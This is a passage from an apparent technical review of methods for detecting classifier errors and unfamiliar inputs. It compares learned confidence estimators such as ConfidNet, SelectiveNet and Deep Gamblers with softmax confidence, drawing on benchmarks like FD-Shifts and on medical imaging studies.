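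They also compared three of these scores on one set of questions: a measure based on a graph of similar answers, the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct, and semantic entropy. For each pair of scores, they took the 10% of questions that were most uncertain under each score, then divided the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. The results ranged from 0.08 to 0.22, while two random selections would give about 0.05. Because the three rankings differ this much, at most one can be close to the ideal. Chen and colleagues do not apply their criticism to estimators trained on hidden states with correctness labels. Such an estimator can catch an error that the model makes consistently, but only if the hidden states behind it differ from those behind consistently correct answers.

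### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Distance scores avoid some of these failures but, as with the unfamiliar ape, they lower confidence for unusual inputs even when the network is right. Suppose 1% of a system's photographs come from night cameras, and the network is right on 97% of these and 95% of the daytime ones. A distance score may rank almost every night photograph lowest in confidence, but the ideal score would rank them highest if time of day is the only information in the features that helps predict errors.

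In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to such methods even for their original purpose of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other, because the features that separate cats from dogs may not separate either from aeroplanes.

However, low uncertainty far from the data is sometimes justified. In the thin outer part of one of the Grefsrud datasets, the neural networks' extreme probabilities almost matched the true class frequencies, while the Gaussian process's probabilities were too close to 0.5.

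### A thousand images with the same confidence

A small example illustrates the four premises. A network labels 1,000 photographs "cow", all with the same softmax confidence. Of these, 900 have ordinary backgrounds, and the network mislabels 2% of them. The other 100 show animals on grass, which the network associates with cows, and it mislabels 40% of them because the animals are actually horses or sheep.

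The classifier makes 18 errors on photographs with ordinary backgrounds and 40 on those with grass, or 58 in all. All the photographs have the same softmax confidence, so it can't rank them and its AUROC is 0.5. If the features record the grass, an estimator trained on right and wrong answers can give the 100 photographs with grass lower confidence. Its AUROC is then 0.81, and rejecting those photographs reduces the error rate among accepted answers from 5.8% to 2%. The estimator can't detect the other 18 errors unless the features contain some other sign of them.

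Now suppose the farm sells its horses and sheep. The photographs look the same and the network gives the same answers, but only 2% of its answers on grass are now wrong. The estimator still ranks those photographs last, and its AUROC falls to 0.5, the same as the constant score's. Rejecting the 100 photographs now discards 98 right answers to avoid two errors, and the error rate among accepted answers stays at 2%.

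The estimator can also become worse than the formula. For example, the set could also include 100 photographs with lower softmax confidence than the rest and an error rate of 20% both before and after the change. If a system must accept 1,000 of the 1,100 photographs, it rejects these 100 when it uses softmax confidence. When it uses the estimator, it rejects the 100 on grass, because the estimator was trained when their error rate was 40%.

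| Error rate among the 1,000 accepted answers | Softmax confidence | Trained estimator |
|---|---|---|
| With horses and sheep on the farm | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| After their sale | 2.0% | 3.8% |

The estimator's choices and its error rate are the same in both rows, but P(wrong | h), the quantity it was trained to estimate, has changed. An individual photograph's activations don't show the change, so detecting it requires new labelled answers or outside knowledge, such as news of the sale.

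### When right and wrong answers share the same features

If two inputs have exactly the same features, they also have the same logits and get the same answer. Any fixed formula or learned estimator applied to those features gives both inputs the same confidence, even if the answer is right for one and wrong for the other.

A fixed score can miss unfamiliar inputs because training does little to make a classifier separate inputs that its task doesn't require it to separate. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

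The same problem affects larger networks. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and, for each set of unfamiliar images, trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. This "oracle" had labelled examples of the kind of images it had to detect, which no deployed system would have, but it still made many mistakes on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible model might separate some features that a linear one can't.

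They distinguished this loss from the one that Ren and colleagues had tried to reduce, in which the features differ but irrelevant directions obscure the difference. Keeping only the feature components that were most useful for a given set of unfamiliar images raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the useful components varied from set to set. On one transformer, the best 32 components for one set made detection worse on textures and nature photographs. A trained estimator could learn which directions matter for the failures in its training data, but other directions may matter for a different kind of failure.

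When inputs overlap in the last hidden layer, an earlier layer may still separate them, as may a second network trained differently. Pearce and colleagues suggest designing networks so that different inputs keep different features, or pretraining them on more varied data, which they consider more promising. In the farm example, if the last layer had not recorded the grass, P(wrong | h) would have been 5.8% for all 1,000 photographs, and no formula or estimator reading that layer could have done better than chance.

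## Estimators trained on a classifier's right and wrong answers

Even when the features separate some errors from correct answers, an estimator has to learn the difference from examples. Researchers developed most methods for this on image classifiers, largely between 2018 and 2022. Some methods train the estimator together with the classifier, and others add it to a classifier that is already trained.

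### A confidence output trained with the classifier

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, gave a classifier a second output, a number c between 0 and 1, computed from the same features as the logits. Training images come with class labels but no confidence labels, so the loss has to encourage sensible values of c indirectly. DeVries and Taylor compare their solution to an exam in which students can ask for hints in exchange for a small deduction, so a good student asks only on questions they would otherwise get wrong.

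The hint is a blend of the softmax output p with the label y, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

loss = −log p′(correct class) − λ·log c

With c = 1, this is ordinary training. As c approaches 0, the blend approaches the correct label and the first term approaches zero, but the penalty −λ·log c grows without limit. After training, there are no labels to blend in, and c is the confidence score.

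Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. Without a hint the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. With c = 0.5 the blended probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6, which cuts the first term to 0.51 and saves 1.10. The penalty is 0.69λ, so the hint lowers the total loss if λ is below about 1.58. If the correct class already has 0.9, the same hint saves only 0.05, and λ would have to be below 0.08. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best c for each example, where p is now the probability of the correct class:

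c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)), or 1 if this is larger than 1

With λ = 0.5, the best c is 0.42 for p = 0.2, 0.67 for p = 0.5 and 1 for any p above two thirds. The confidence output doesn't have the label, so it can't use this formula directly and has to learn which features tend to go with a low p.

During training, c often drifted to 1 for every image. DeVries and Taylor therefore set a budget for the average of −log c. After each update, they raised λ if the average was over budget and lowered it if it was under. They also gave hints on only half of each batch, because otherwise the network could rely on hints instead of learning difficult class boundaries.

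They tested the score on out-of-distribution detection, with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and five pooled sets of unfamiliar images. The baseline was the maximum softmax probability of a network trained without the extra output. The score lowered FPR95 from 40.9% to 28.9% on one architecture, from 36.1% to 23.3% on another and from 41.6% to 19.2% on VGG13. Classification error rose by about 0.2 percentage points. Results on random noise were inconsistent. For uniform noise, FPR95 fell from 74.9% to 11.7% on the first architecture but rose from 20.7% to 65.7% on VGG13.

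### Predicting the probability of the true class

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained a second network, ConfidNet, to judge a classifier's answers without changing the classifier. ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, which is its target. If the classifier labels a cat "dog", with 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for cat, the maximum softmax probability is 0.7 but the target is 0.2. When the classifier is right, the two are equal.

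The target has two guarantees for a classifier with K classes:

- If the true class has a probability above 1/2, the answer is right, because the probabilities sum to 1 and no other class can have as much.
- If the true class has a probability below 1/K, the answer is wrong, because the largest of K probabilities is at least 1/K.

When the true-class probability is between 1/K and 1/2, where K is the number of classes, the answer can be right or wrong. With ten classes, a classifier that gives the true class 0.4 is right if no other class has more than 0.3, but wrong if another has 0.45. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice between the true-class probabilities of right and wrong answers. However, the guarantees apply to the true-class probability, which can't be computed without the label. ConfidNet only estimates it, and an estimate above 1/2 doesn't guarantee that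 the answer is right.

ConfidNet passes the last hidden layer's features through five further layers to get its estimate ĉ, and training minimises the average squared difference from the target c*:

loss = (1/N)·Σᵢ (ĉ(xᵢ) − c*(xᵢ, yᵢ))²

The output that minimizes this loss is the average true-class probability among inputs with the same features. If the softmax output already equals the actual class probabilities, that average is Σₖ pₖ², which gives the same ranking as DOCTOR's first score. ConfidNet could then at best learn a formula that needs no training and still ranks some answers wrongly. For example, the formula scores probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) at 0.52 and (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) at 0.46, although the second answer is more likely to be right. ConfidNet can therefore beat the maximum softmax probability only where the softmax output is wrong in a way that the features reveal.

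Once the new layers are trained, Corbière and colleagues copy the classifier's feature extractor and fine-tune the copy for confidence alone, so the classifier's answers stay the same. They compared ConfidNet with Trust Score and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures the entropy of the averaged output. These are the AUROCs for failure detection, in per cent:

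| Data | Maximum softmax probability | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 97.13 | 97.15 | 97.52 | 97.83 |
| House numbers | 93.20 | 92.85 | 92.16 | 93.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.53 | 92.08 | 88.47 | 92.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.67 | 86.09 | 84.17 | 86.28 |
| Road scenes, pixel by pixel | 84.42 | 84.58 | 68.33 | 85.02 |

On test images from the same source as the training images, ConfidNet came first every time, but it beat the maximum softmax probability by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. The gain looks larger when measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which focuses on errors. Precision here is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. On CIFAR-10, the area rose from 45.4% to 49.9%.

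In a follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) used the same estimator to adapt road-scene models to a new source of images. The model labels the new images itself and retrains on the labels with the highest confidence, so a better confidence score should let fewer wrong labels into the training set.

### Networks trained to abstain

A system that will reject 30% of its inputs doesn't need to classify those inputs well. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) compares this to an exam where students choose five of ten questions to answer, each on a different topic. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably score higher than one who studies all ten.

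SelectiveNet has three outputs on top of shared layers. One predicts the class, one gives a selection score g between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary output also predicts the class but is used only in training. The user picks a target coverage t, and training minimises

½·[Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + 32·max(0, t − ḡ)²] + ½·(average auxiliary loss)

where ℓᵢ is the prediction loss on example i and ḡ is the average selection score. Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. With every g at 1, the part in square brackets is 0.6. Setting the last g to 0 lowers it to 0.13 if the target coverage is 75%. If the target is 90%, the penalty adds 0.72, and rejecting the hard example outright no longer pays. The auxiliary loss makes the shared layers learn from all the images. Without it, the network could settle on a subset of the training images before it had learned useful features, and overfit to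 it.

Training doesn't produce exactly the target coverage. On CIFAR-10, a SelectiveNet trained for 75% coverage accepted 80.2% of the test images. An ordinary network missed the target by more, accepting 64.2%, because Geifman and El-Yaniv had set its softmax threshold on training images, where networks are more confident. They correct the coverage by choosing the threshold on a separate set of images, which needs no labels because only the share accepted matters. During training, g is also a fractional weight, so the network doesn't reject anything outright until it is in use. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) addresses this mismatch by training with yes-or-no selections that still allow gradient-based training.

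SelectiveNet needs a separate network for each target coverage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, avoid this by adding one class, "abstain", to the softmax and changing the loss to

−log(p(correct class) + p(abstain)/o)

The name comes from a horse race in which a gambler can bet on any horse, for a payoff of o, or keep some of the money. The payoff must lie between 1 and the number of classes. With o = 2.2, a network that assigns probability 0.2 to the correct class and 0.8 to the wrong classes has a loss of 1.61. Moving 0.7 from the wrong classes to "abstain" reduces the loss to 0.66.

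The best amount to hold back can be calculated. If the top class has a true probability of q and the rest is spread thinly over many classes, it is

p(abstain) = o(1 − q)/(o − 1), up to a maximum of 1

With o = 2.2 this is 0.18 when q is 0.9, 0.73 when q is 0.6, and 1 when q is 0.45 or less. For such inputs the ideal abstain output gives the same ranking as Chow's rule and adds nothing new. Liu and colleagues also point out that the optimal rejection score follows from the class probabilities without any training. They argue that the benefit comes from the loss leading the network to learn better features.

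The published error rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Images accepted | Maximum softmax probability | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Liu and colleagues copied the first two columns from the SelectiveNet paper. Their network was more accurate before it rejected anything, so part of its lead doesn't come from choosing what to reject. The lead disappears at 70% coverage, where error rates of 0.42% and 0.32% are only about 29 and 22 errors in 7,000 images. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also adds an abstain class, but it gradually replaces the training labels with a mixture of the labels and the network's own predictions. It reduced the error to 6.05% at full coverage and 1.93% at 90%.

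Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, separated the effect of the training on the classifier from the quality of the trained score. They trained networks with all three methods, discarded the selection output or the abstain class, recomputed the softmax over the ordinary classes and ranked answers by the maximum softmax probability. This fixed formula selected answers better than the trained score on every dataset and at every coverage. The training helped by producing better classifiers. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 85.7% after ordinary training and 86.2% to 86.5% after the three methods. Feng and colleagues argue that a separate selection output has its own parameters, which can fail to generalise even when the classifier does well. They recommend using the special training but discarding the score it was meant to produce.

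Both designs are still current as reference points, and *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) sets them out in detail.

### Reading several layers

ConfidNet takes only the last hidden layer as input. *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (Chen, Navrátil and colleagues, 2018) uses all the layers of a trained network. It trains a small linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the image's class, then trains a "meta-model" on their outputs to predict whether the network's answer was right. The meta-model can learn that disagreement between layers often means an error. MACS uses the same sign without training on right and wrong answers.

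For comparison they trained other meta-models on the final softmax output alone. They did everything twice, once with clean CIFAR-10 labels and once after replacing 30% of the training labels with wrong ones. The test labels were clean both times:

| Score (AUROC) | Clean training labels | 30% wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Meta-model on the softmax output | 0.91 | 0.80 |
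| Meta-model on all layers | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The meta-models in the table are gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. A logistic regression on all layers scored 0.88 on clean labels, slightly worse than softmax, and 0.87 on noisy labels, nearly as good as the trees.

With clean labels, using the hidden layers gave no improvement. With noisy labels, about 0.06 of the improvement came from using the whole softmax output instead of its largest entry, and another 0.08 came from the hidden layers. Noisy labels seem to damage the output probabilities more than the information in the hidden layers. The gain therefore depends on how good the original softmax score was, and a comparison on a well-trained network may miss it.

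*Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (2022) also attaches small linear layers to several hidden layers of a finished network, but the resulting meta-model outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter αₖ per class. The expected probability of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means that the distribution is more concentrated. Parameters of (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each of three classes an expected probability of a third, so a single softmax output can't distinguish them. The parameters (100, 100, 100) represent near certainty that the image is ambiguous, while (1, 1, 1) leaves the class probabilities almost entirely undetermined, as would be appropriate for an unfamiliar image.

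### Training on outliers

Unfamiliar images are much easier to collect than a classifier's mistakes. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds them to the classifier's training, with a second term in the loss:

loss = (usual loss on familiar images) + λ·(outlier loss on unfamiliar images)

For a classifier, the outlier loss is smallest when the softmax output is the same for all classes, so with ten classes it pushes every probability towards 0.1. After training, the score is still the maximum softmax probability. The method makes this fixed formula work better by changing the network, without adding a separate estimator. The effect carried over to test outliers that differed from those used in training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the outliers have to be collected. They are not examples of errors on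 familiar images.

Conversely, DeVries and Taylor used misclassified familiar images to set the threshold for rejecting unfamiliar ones. On one architecture, the learned confidence had a lower detection error than the maximum softmax probability when thresholds were set on real unfamiliar images (10.9% against 11.6%), but a higher one when they were set on misclassified images (12.7% against 11.8%). On the other two architectures, the learned confidence had the lower error with both kinds of threshold.

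### Too few mistakes to learn from

The main difficulty for these estimators is that, like Gogulapati's regression, they have few classifier errors to learn from, especially on the images the classifier was trained on. In the ConfidNet experiments, the CIFAR-100 classifier got 95.6% of its training images right but only 66.0% of the validation images. If a classifier fits its training set completely, that set provides no errors to learn from.

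DeVries and Taylor found that their network then began to give low confidence to images it should have classified easily. The budget rule may explain this. If the network classifies every training image correctly, it needs few hints, so the penalty falls below the budget and the rule keeps lowering λ until using hints adds little to the loss. At λ = 0.05, the c that minimizes the loss is 0.48 for an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.9. To keep some training images difficult, they used strong image augmentation, including masking out random patches.

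Corbière and colleagues' target, the true-class probability, partly addresses the same problem. It separates a correct answer at 0.55 from one at 0.99, which a right-or-wrong label treats alike, so even correct answers carry some information. Training on right-or-wrong labels lowered the area under the precision–recall curve on CIFAR-10 from 49.9% to 48.0%. Two losses designed for such cases, focal loss and one that directly penalises errors ranked above correct answers, did no better. Dividing the true-class probability by the largest probability gives every correct answer a target of 1. This did worse than the undivided probability on CIFAR-10, at 48.8%, but better on the road scenes, where each pixel is an example and errors are plentiful.

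Training the estimator on data the classifier hasn't seen, where the classifier makes more mistakes, did not clearly help in tests by Corbière and colleagues. When they held out 10% of the training images for this, the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 57.3% to 33.4% for the small network on handwritten digits and from 49.9% to 48.9% on CIFAR-10, and rose from 73.7% to 73.9% on CIFAR-100. An accurate classifier makes few errors on a small held-out set too, and a larger set would leave less data for training the classifier.

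The whitebox experiment trained its classifier on 30,000 images instead of 50,000, and the classifier reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 92.5% reported for the usual training set. But the meta-model's 10,000 images should have included roughly 1,000 errors, compared with the 76 that Gogulapati had. The meta-model still only matched the maximum softmax probability on clean labels, perhaps because that score already reflected most of the signs of error.

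Neither repair prepares the estimator for different data, but meta-learning is one proposal for doing so. Each training step splits the examples into two groups that differ, for instance, in how many errors they contain or in the kind of image. It makes a trial update on the first group, measures the updated estimator's loss on the second, and adjusts the original parameters to reduce both losses. The estimator then learns mostly what the two groups have in common, which protects it only against differences that resemble those between the groups.

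### Calibrators fitted on familiar data

Even an estimator with one or two parameters can go wrong on new data. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict numerical properties of materials and molecules, such as a compound's formation energy. Each prediction had an error bar based on the disagreement among several models. They adjusted the error bars to match the errors on familiar test data, using either a linear rescaling or a small neural network. They then applied the same adjustment to compounds containing an element they had left out of training.

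The shift was large for fluorine, where the average error in formation energy rose from 0.036 to 1.091 electronvolts per atom. For iron it rose only from 0.037 to 0.064. In the fluorine test, the neural network almost eliminated miscalibration on familiar compounds, but the simpler rescaling worked slightly better on the new ones. In some of Dale and colleagues' tests, calibrating on familiar data made the error bars on unfamiliar data worse.

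For example, suppose the original error bars are twice as wide as necessary on familiar compounds. The calibrator learns to halve them, and it then also halves the bars on fluorine compounds, where the errors are thirty times larger and the bars were already too narrow.

However, some adjustments that failed on familiar data still improved the error bars on unfamiliar data. Dale and colleagues also used the uncertainties to choose new compounds for the training set, adding the most uncertain first. On fluorine compounds, with or without calibration, picking at random did as well or better until they had added about a fifth of the available data. These results are weaker evidence about ranking a classifier's answers, because linear rescaling changes the width of the error bars but not their order.

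### Checking a claimed win

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, July 2026) reported one of the largest advantages for a learned estimator, with an AUROC of 79.0% compared with 50.5% for the maximum softmax probability. The detector takes activations from five points in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and treats them as signals. It summarises each with frequency measurements, wavelets (which describe a signal at several scales) and simple statistics. A small recurrent network then combines the five summaries into a probability of failure.

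The 79.0 is the average of three training runs that differed only in their random seed. The runs scored 50.0, 90.9 and 96.2, so one learned nothing and the other two did very well. The standard deviation is 25.3 points, almost as large as the claimed advantage. Arunan acknowledges the instability and suggests training several detectors and combining them.

The baseline AUROC of 50.5% is even harder to accept, because it means that softmax confidence is no better than chance at ranking the errors of a network with 94% accuracy. Other CIFAR-10 studies report far higher baselines: 92.3% in Gogulapati's experiment, 91.5% in Corbière and colleagues', 91% in the whitebox study and 90.8% in the 2022 comparison by Zhu and colleagues. Arunan attributes the low baselines to the difficulty of detecting natural misclassifications, but the other studies tested the same thing. A fault in Arunan's setup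 seems more likely, though the reported results don't show what it was. Against a baseline of 91% or 92%, one of the three runs would be ahead, one about level and one far behind.

The final evaluation may also have included images used to train the detector. In the first stage of training, the detector learns from the classifier's right and wrong answers on "the validation set". The final evaluation also uses misclassified images from the CIFAR-10 validation set, and Arunan doesn't state whether the two groups of images were separate. CIFAR-10 has training and test sets but no official validation set, so the name doesn't show whether they were. If the groups overlapped, the detector, which has 1.3 million parameters, could have memorised many of the errors. Even if they didn't, training stopped when the validation AUROC stopped improving, which favours the detector if that was the score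 reported.

The frequency measurements also contribute less than the title suggests. Removing the frequency branch raised AUROC from 90.9% to 95.8% in the one run Arunan used for such tests, although the two versions trained for different numbers of epochs. The frequency difference between successive layers averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with standard deviations of about 1. This gap is statistically significant with 10,000 images, but if both groups followed bell curves, it would separate wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only about 54%.

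A convincing test would train the detector on one set of images, evaluate it on another, use more than three seeds, and compare the results with a softmax baseline that performs at its usual level on the same network.

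## Fixed and learned scores compared on shifted images

Arunan's result is hard to compare with others partly because research groups have each used their own classifiers, images and measures. In 2022 Jaeger and colleagues tested the main fixed scores and learned estimators on a single benchmark, FD-Shifts. None of the newer methods beat softmax confidence across its tests, and later papers have treated it as the score to beat.

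### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Researchers on failure detection, out-of-distribution detection and selective classification had rarely tested one another's methods. Nobody had compared all three of ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and the confidence output of DeVries and Taylor, though they are closely related. Most studies also tested only on images from the training source or images of new classes. Jaeger and colleagues argued that many real failures happen on images that belong to the training classes but look different from the training images.

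Their benchmark therefore covers all the kinds of shift described earlier:

- **New sources.** iWildCam has photographs of animals from automatic cameras, with new camera sites in the shifted test. CAMELYON has images of lymph-node tissue, with a new hospital in the shifted test.
- **New subtypes.** BREEDS sorts ImageNet photographs into 13 broad categories and tests on subtypes that were absent from training. A version of CIFAR-100 does the same on a smaller scale.
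- **Corruption.** The tests use the standard corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
- **New classes.** They range from held-out animal species to house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

The benchmark uses AURC because some methods change the classifier as well as the score. ConfidNet had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its inventors had reported. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and dropout had a better AURC on both datasets.

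The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, so 62.3 means an average error rate of 6.2% among accepted answers across all thresholds. The classifiers were small convolutional networks. In the dropout column, the score is the largest softmax probability after averaging 50 runs.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | The same with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 |
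| iWildCam, new cameras | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 |
| BREEDS, familiar | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 175 | 173 | 176 | 185 |
| CAMELYON, familiar | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, new subtypes | 230 | 217 | 232 | 376 |
| CIFAR-10, familiar | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 |
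| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

ConfidNet did worst on iWildCam, where its AURC was more than double that of softmax confidence. Shift can't be the main cause, because the gap was already there on familiar cameras (143 against 62.3) and barely changed on new ones (144 against 69.5). The network got about 24% of the familiar images wrong, so a random ranking would score about 240. ConfidNet therefore ranked errors better than chance, but much worse than softmax confidence did.

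On BREEDS, the two had almost the same AURC under shift, at 176 and 175. ConfidNet did better on CAMELYON, where its AURC was half that of softmax confidence on images from familiar hospitals and 132 against 143 at the new one. The result at the new hospital is less certain than it looks, because scores on CAMELYON varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs instead of the usual five.

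In the 23 tests on convolutional networks, including those with new classes, ConfidNet had a lower (better) AURC than the maximum softmax probability in ten, tied in one and had a higher one in twelve. Many of the differences were tiny, and Traub and colleagues later showed that a few confident errors can change AURC substantially. ConfidNet and softmax confidence seem about equal, except on iWildCam, where ConfidNet failed badly. Choosing ConfidNet without labelled data from the intended use would risk a similar failure for a small expected gain.

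The other two trained scores fell behind more clearly on shifted images. Deep Gamblers had the lowest AURC on familiar CAMELYON images, but 218 at the new hospital. The Deep Gamblers network's dropout-averaged softmax did even worse there, at 273, so at least part of the problem was in the network rather than in its abstain score. DeVries and Taylor's confidence output was the best of the twelve methods on familiar CIFAR-10 images, a dataset they had used themselves. On CAMELYON, its AURC was 33.8 on familiar images and 282 at the new hospital.

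Jaeger and colleagues checked their versions of the methods against the published results, which makes faulty copies an unlikely explanation.

### Which scores found wholly new classes

When the new images were unrelated to the classifier's task, the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance did best. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with TinyImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs, AURC was 270 for the maximum logit, 285 for ConfidNet and 321 for the maximum softmax probability. All three figures are large because the test contains many images from new classes, and every answer on those images is wrong. For a vision transformer trained on house numbers and tested with CIFAR-10, AURC was 48.8 for the Mahalanobis distance and 52.7 for softmax confidence.

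The advantage was less consistent for new classes within the same subject. On the transformer, the Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence on held-out digits (124 against 147) but was the worst of all the scores on held-out animal species (360 against 267).

It was also much worse than softmax confidence when the classes stayed the same, with an AURC of 158 against 70.0 for new subtypes in CIFAR-100 and 95.1 against 62.5 at the new CAMELYON hospital. As with the night photographs, distance scores give low confidence to unusual images even when the network classifies them correctly. The better choice of score therefore depends on whether a user expects unrelated inputs or images from new cameras or hospitals, and many systems will receive both.

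No single version of softmax confidence was best in every case either. Dropout averaging improved most results on convolutional networks, but on the transformer it worsened the AURC at the new CAMELYON hospital from 62.5 to 304.

Changing the classifier often mattered more than changing the score. Replacing the convolutional network with the transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, cut the AURC of softmax confidence on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 289 to 69.0. The two networks ranked their answers about equally well, but the transformer made fewer errors. On iWildCam the transformer did worse than the convolutional network, with an AURC of 86.1 against 62.3 on familiar cameras.

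Jaeger and colleagues tested ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's method only on the convolutional networks in their benchmark. On the transformer they compared fixed scores and dropout, so the results don't show how an estimator trained on the features of a large pretrained model would compare with the fixed scores.

### The same answer from medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reached a similar conclusion using a different measure. They compared nine scores on six datasets: tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The scores included softmax confidence, DOCTOR, Trust Score, ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of separately trained networks.

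Bernhardt and colleagues wanted to measure the ranking alone, so instead of AURC they used AUROC and the share of errors a system accepts when it accepts 80% of right answers. They also trained every ordinary network with dropout, including the one used for the softmax baseline. Some earlier studies had compared dropout scores with the softmax output of a network trained without dropout, which mixes the effects of the training and the score.

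No method beat softmax confidence consistently. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but didn't reliably rank their answers better. Trust Score did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the feature space. This fits how it works, since a ratio of distances to two classes is informative only if the classes lie apart. Softmax confidence still performed well when the researchers repeated the tests on two other architectures, though they left out ConfidNet because of its computational demands.

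These tests used images from the same source as the training data, except for the tissue slides, whose training and test images came from different clinical centres. The results therefore provide little evidence about shift, but they show that the learned estimator has difficulties even without it. There is also much room for improvement. AUROC exceeded 0.75 on every dataset, but at the 80% setting the systems would still have accepted a large share of the errors on most datasets.

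### What a distance adds to softmax confidence

If no hidden-layer score beats softmax confidence alone, one might still improve it in combination. Gogulapati's regression failed at this. In October 2026, Shin and Kim tried to find out which part of the features is worth adding, using ImageNet classifiers and a systematic experiment that varied three choices separately:

- which directions of the feature space to measure in;
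- how to measure distance, for example with a Gaussian model or with nearest neighbours;
- whether to compare an image with all the training images or only with those of its predicted class.

A distance score used alone depended most on what it was compared with. Using the predicted class instead of the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 points on ViT-B/16, while the choice of directions changed it by 2.1 points and the choice of distance by 1.5. When Shin and Kim combined the score with softmax confidence, the gain from using the predicted class fell to about 0.2 points on every network.

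They attribute this to training, which encourages the features to vary along the directions that the output layer uses to separate classes. A distance measured over all the features therefore mostly measures how clearly an image belongs to its class, which softmax confidence already reflects. Gogulapati's distance to the class average was a score of this kind. Its overlap with softmax confidence explains why it did not help, but the harm it did came from the weight that the regression gave it.

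Shin and Kim therefore remove those directions and measure what is left. Their method, CANARY, has four steps:

1. Take the features of the training images that the classifier got right, find the 512 directions in which they vary most, and discard those directions. On ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 of 768 dimensions, and the part of an image's features that lies in them is its residual.
2. Compare a new image's residual with those of correctly classified training images from the predicted class, and take the distance to the 100th nearest.
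3. Turn the distance into a percentile s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Turn softmax confidence into a percentile s_m in the same way, so that a low value of either is a warning.
4. Combine the two as

S = w·ln s_m + (1 − w)·ln s_r

The weight w determines how much an unusual residual, which has a low s_r, reduces S. Suppose two answers both have s_m = 0.5, but s_r is 0.6 for one and 0.01 for the other. With w = 0.95, the value that suited ViT-B/16, the lower s_r reduces S as much as a drop in s_m from 0.5 to 0.40 would. With w = 0.70, the value for EfficientNet-B4, it reduces S as much as a drop in s_m from 0.5 to 0.09 would.

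The nearest-neighbour distance does not require choosing a Gaussian model to suit each network. Residuals within a class were nearly Gaussian on ViT-B/16, but on Swin-B and the convolutional networks they had many more extreme values than a Gaussian allows. A separate covariance matrix for each class worked well on ViT-B/16 and poorly on the other networks. The nearest-neighbour distance came close to the best Gaussian model on ViT-B/16 and beat every Gaussian model on the others. ViM also measures a residual, but it uses only the residual's length and ignores the predicted class.

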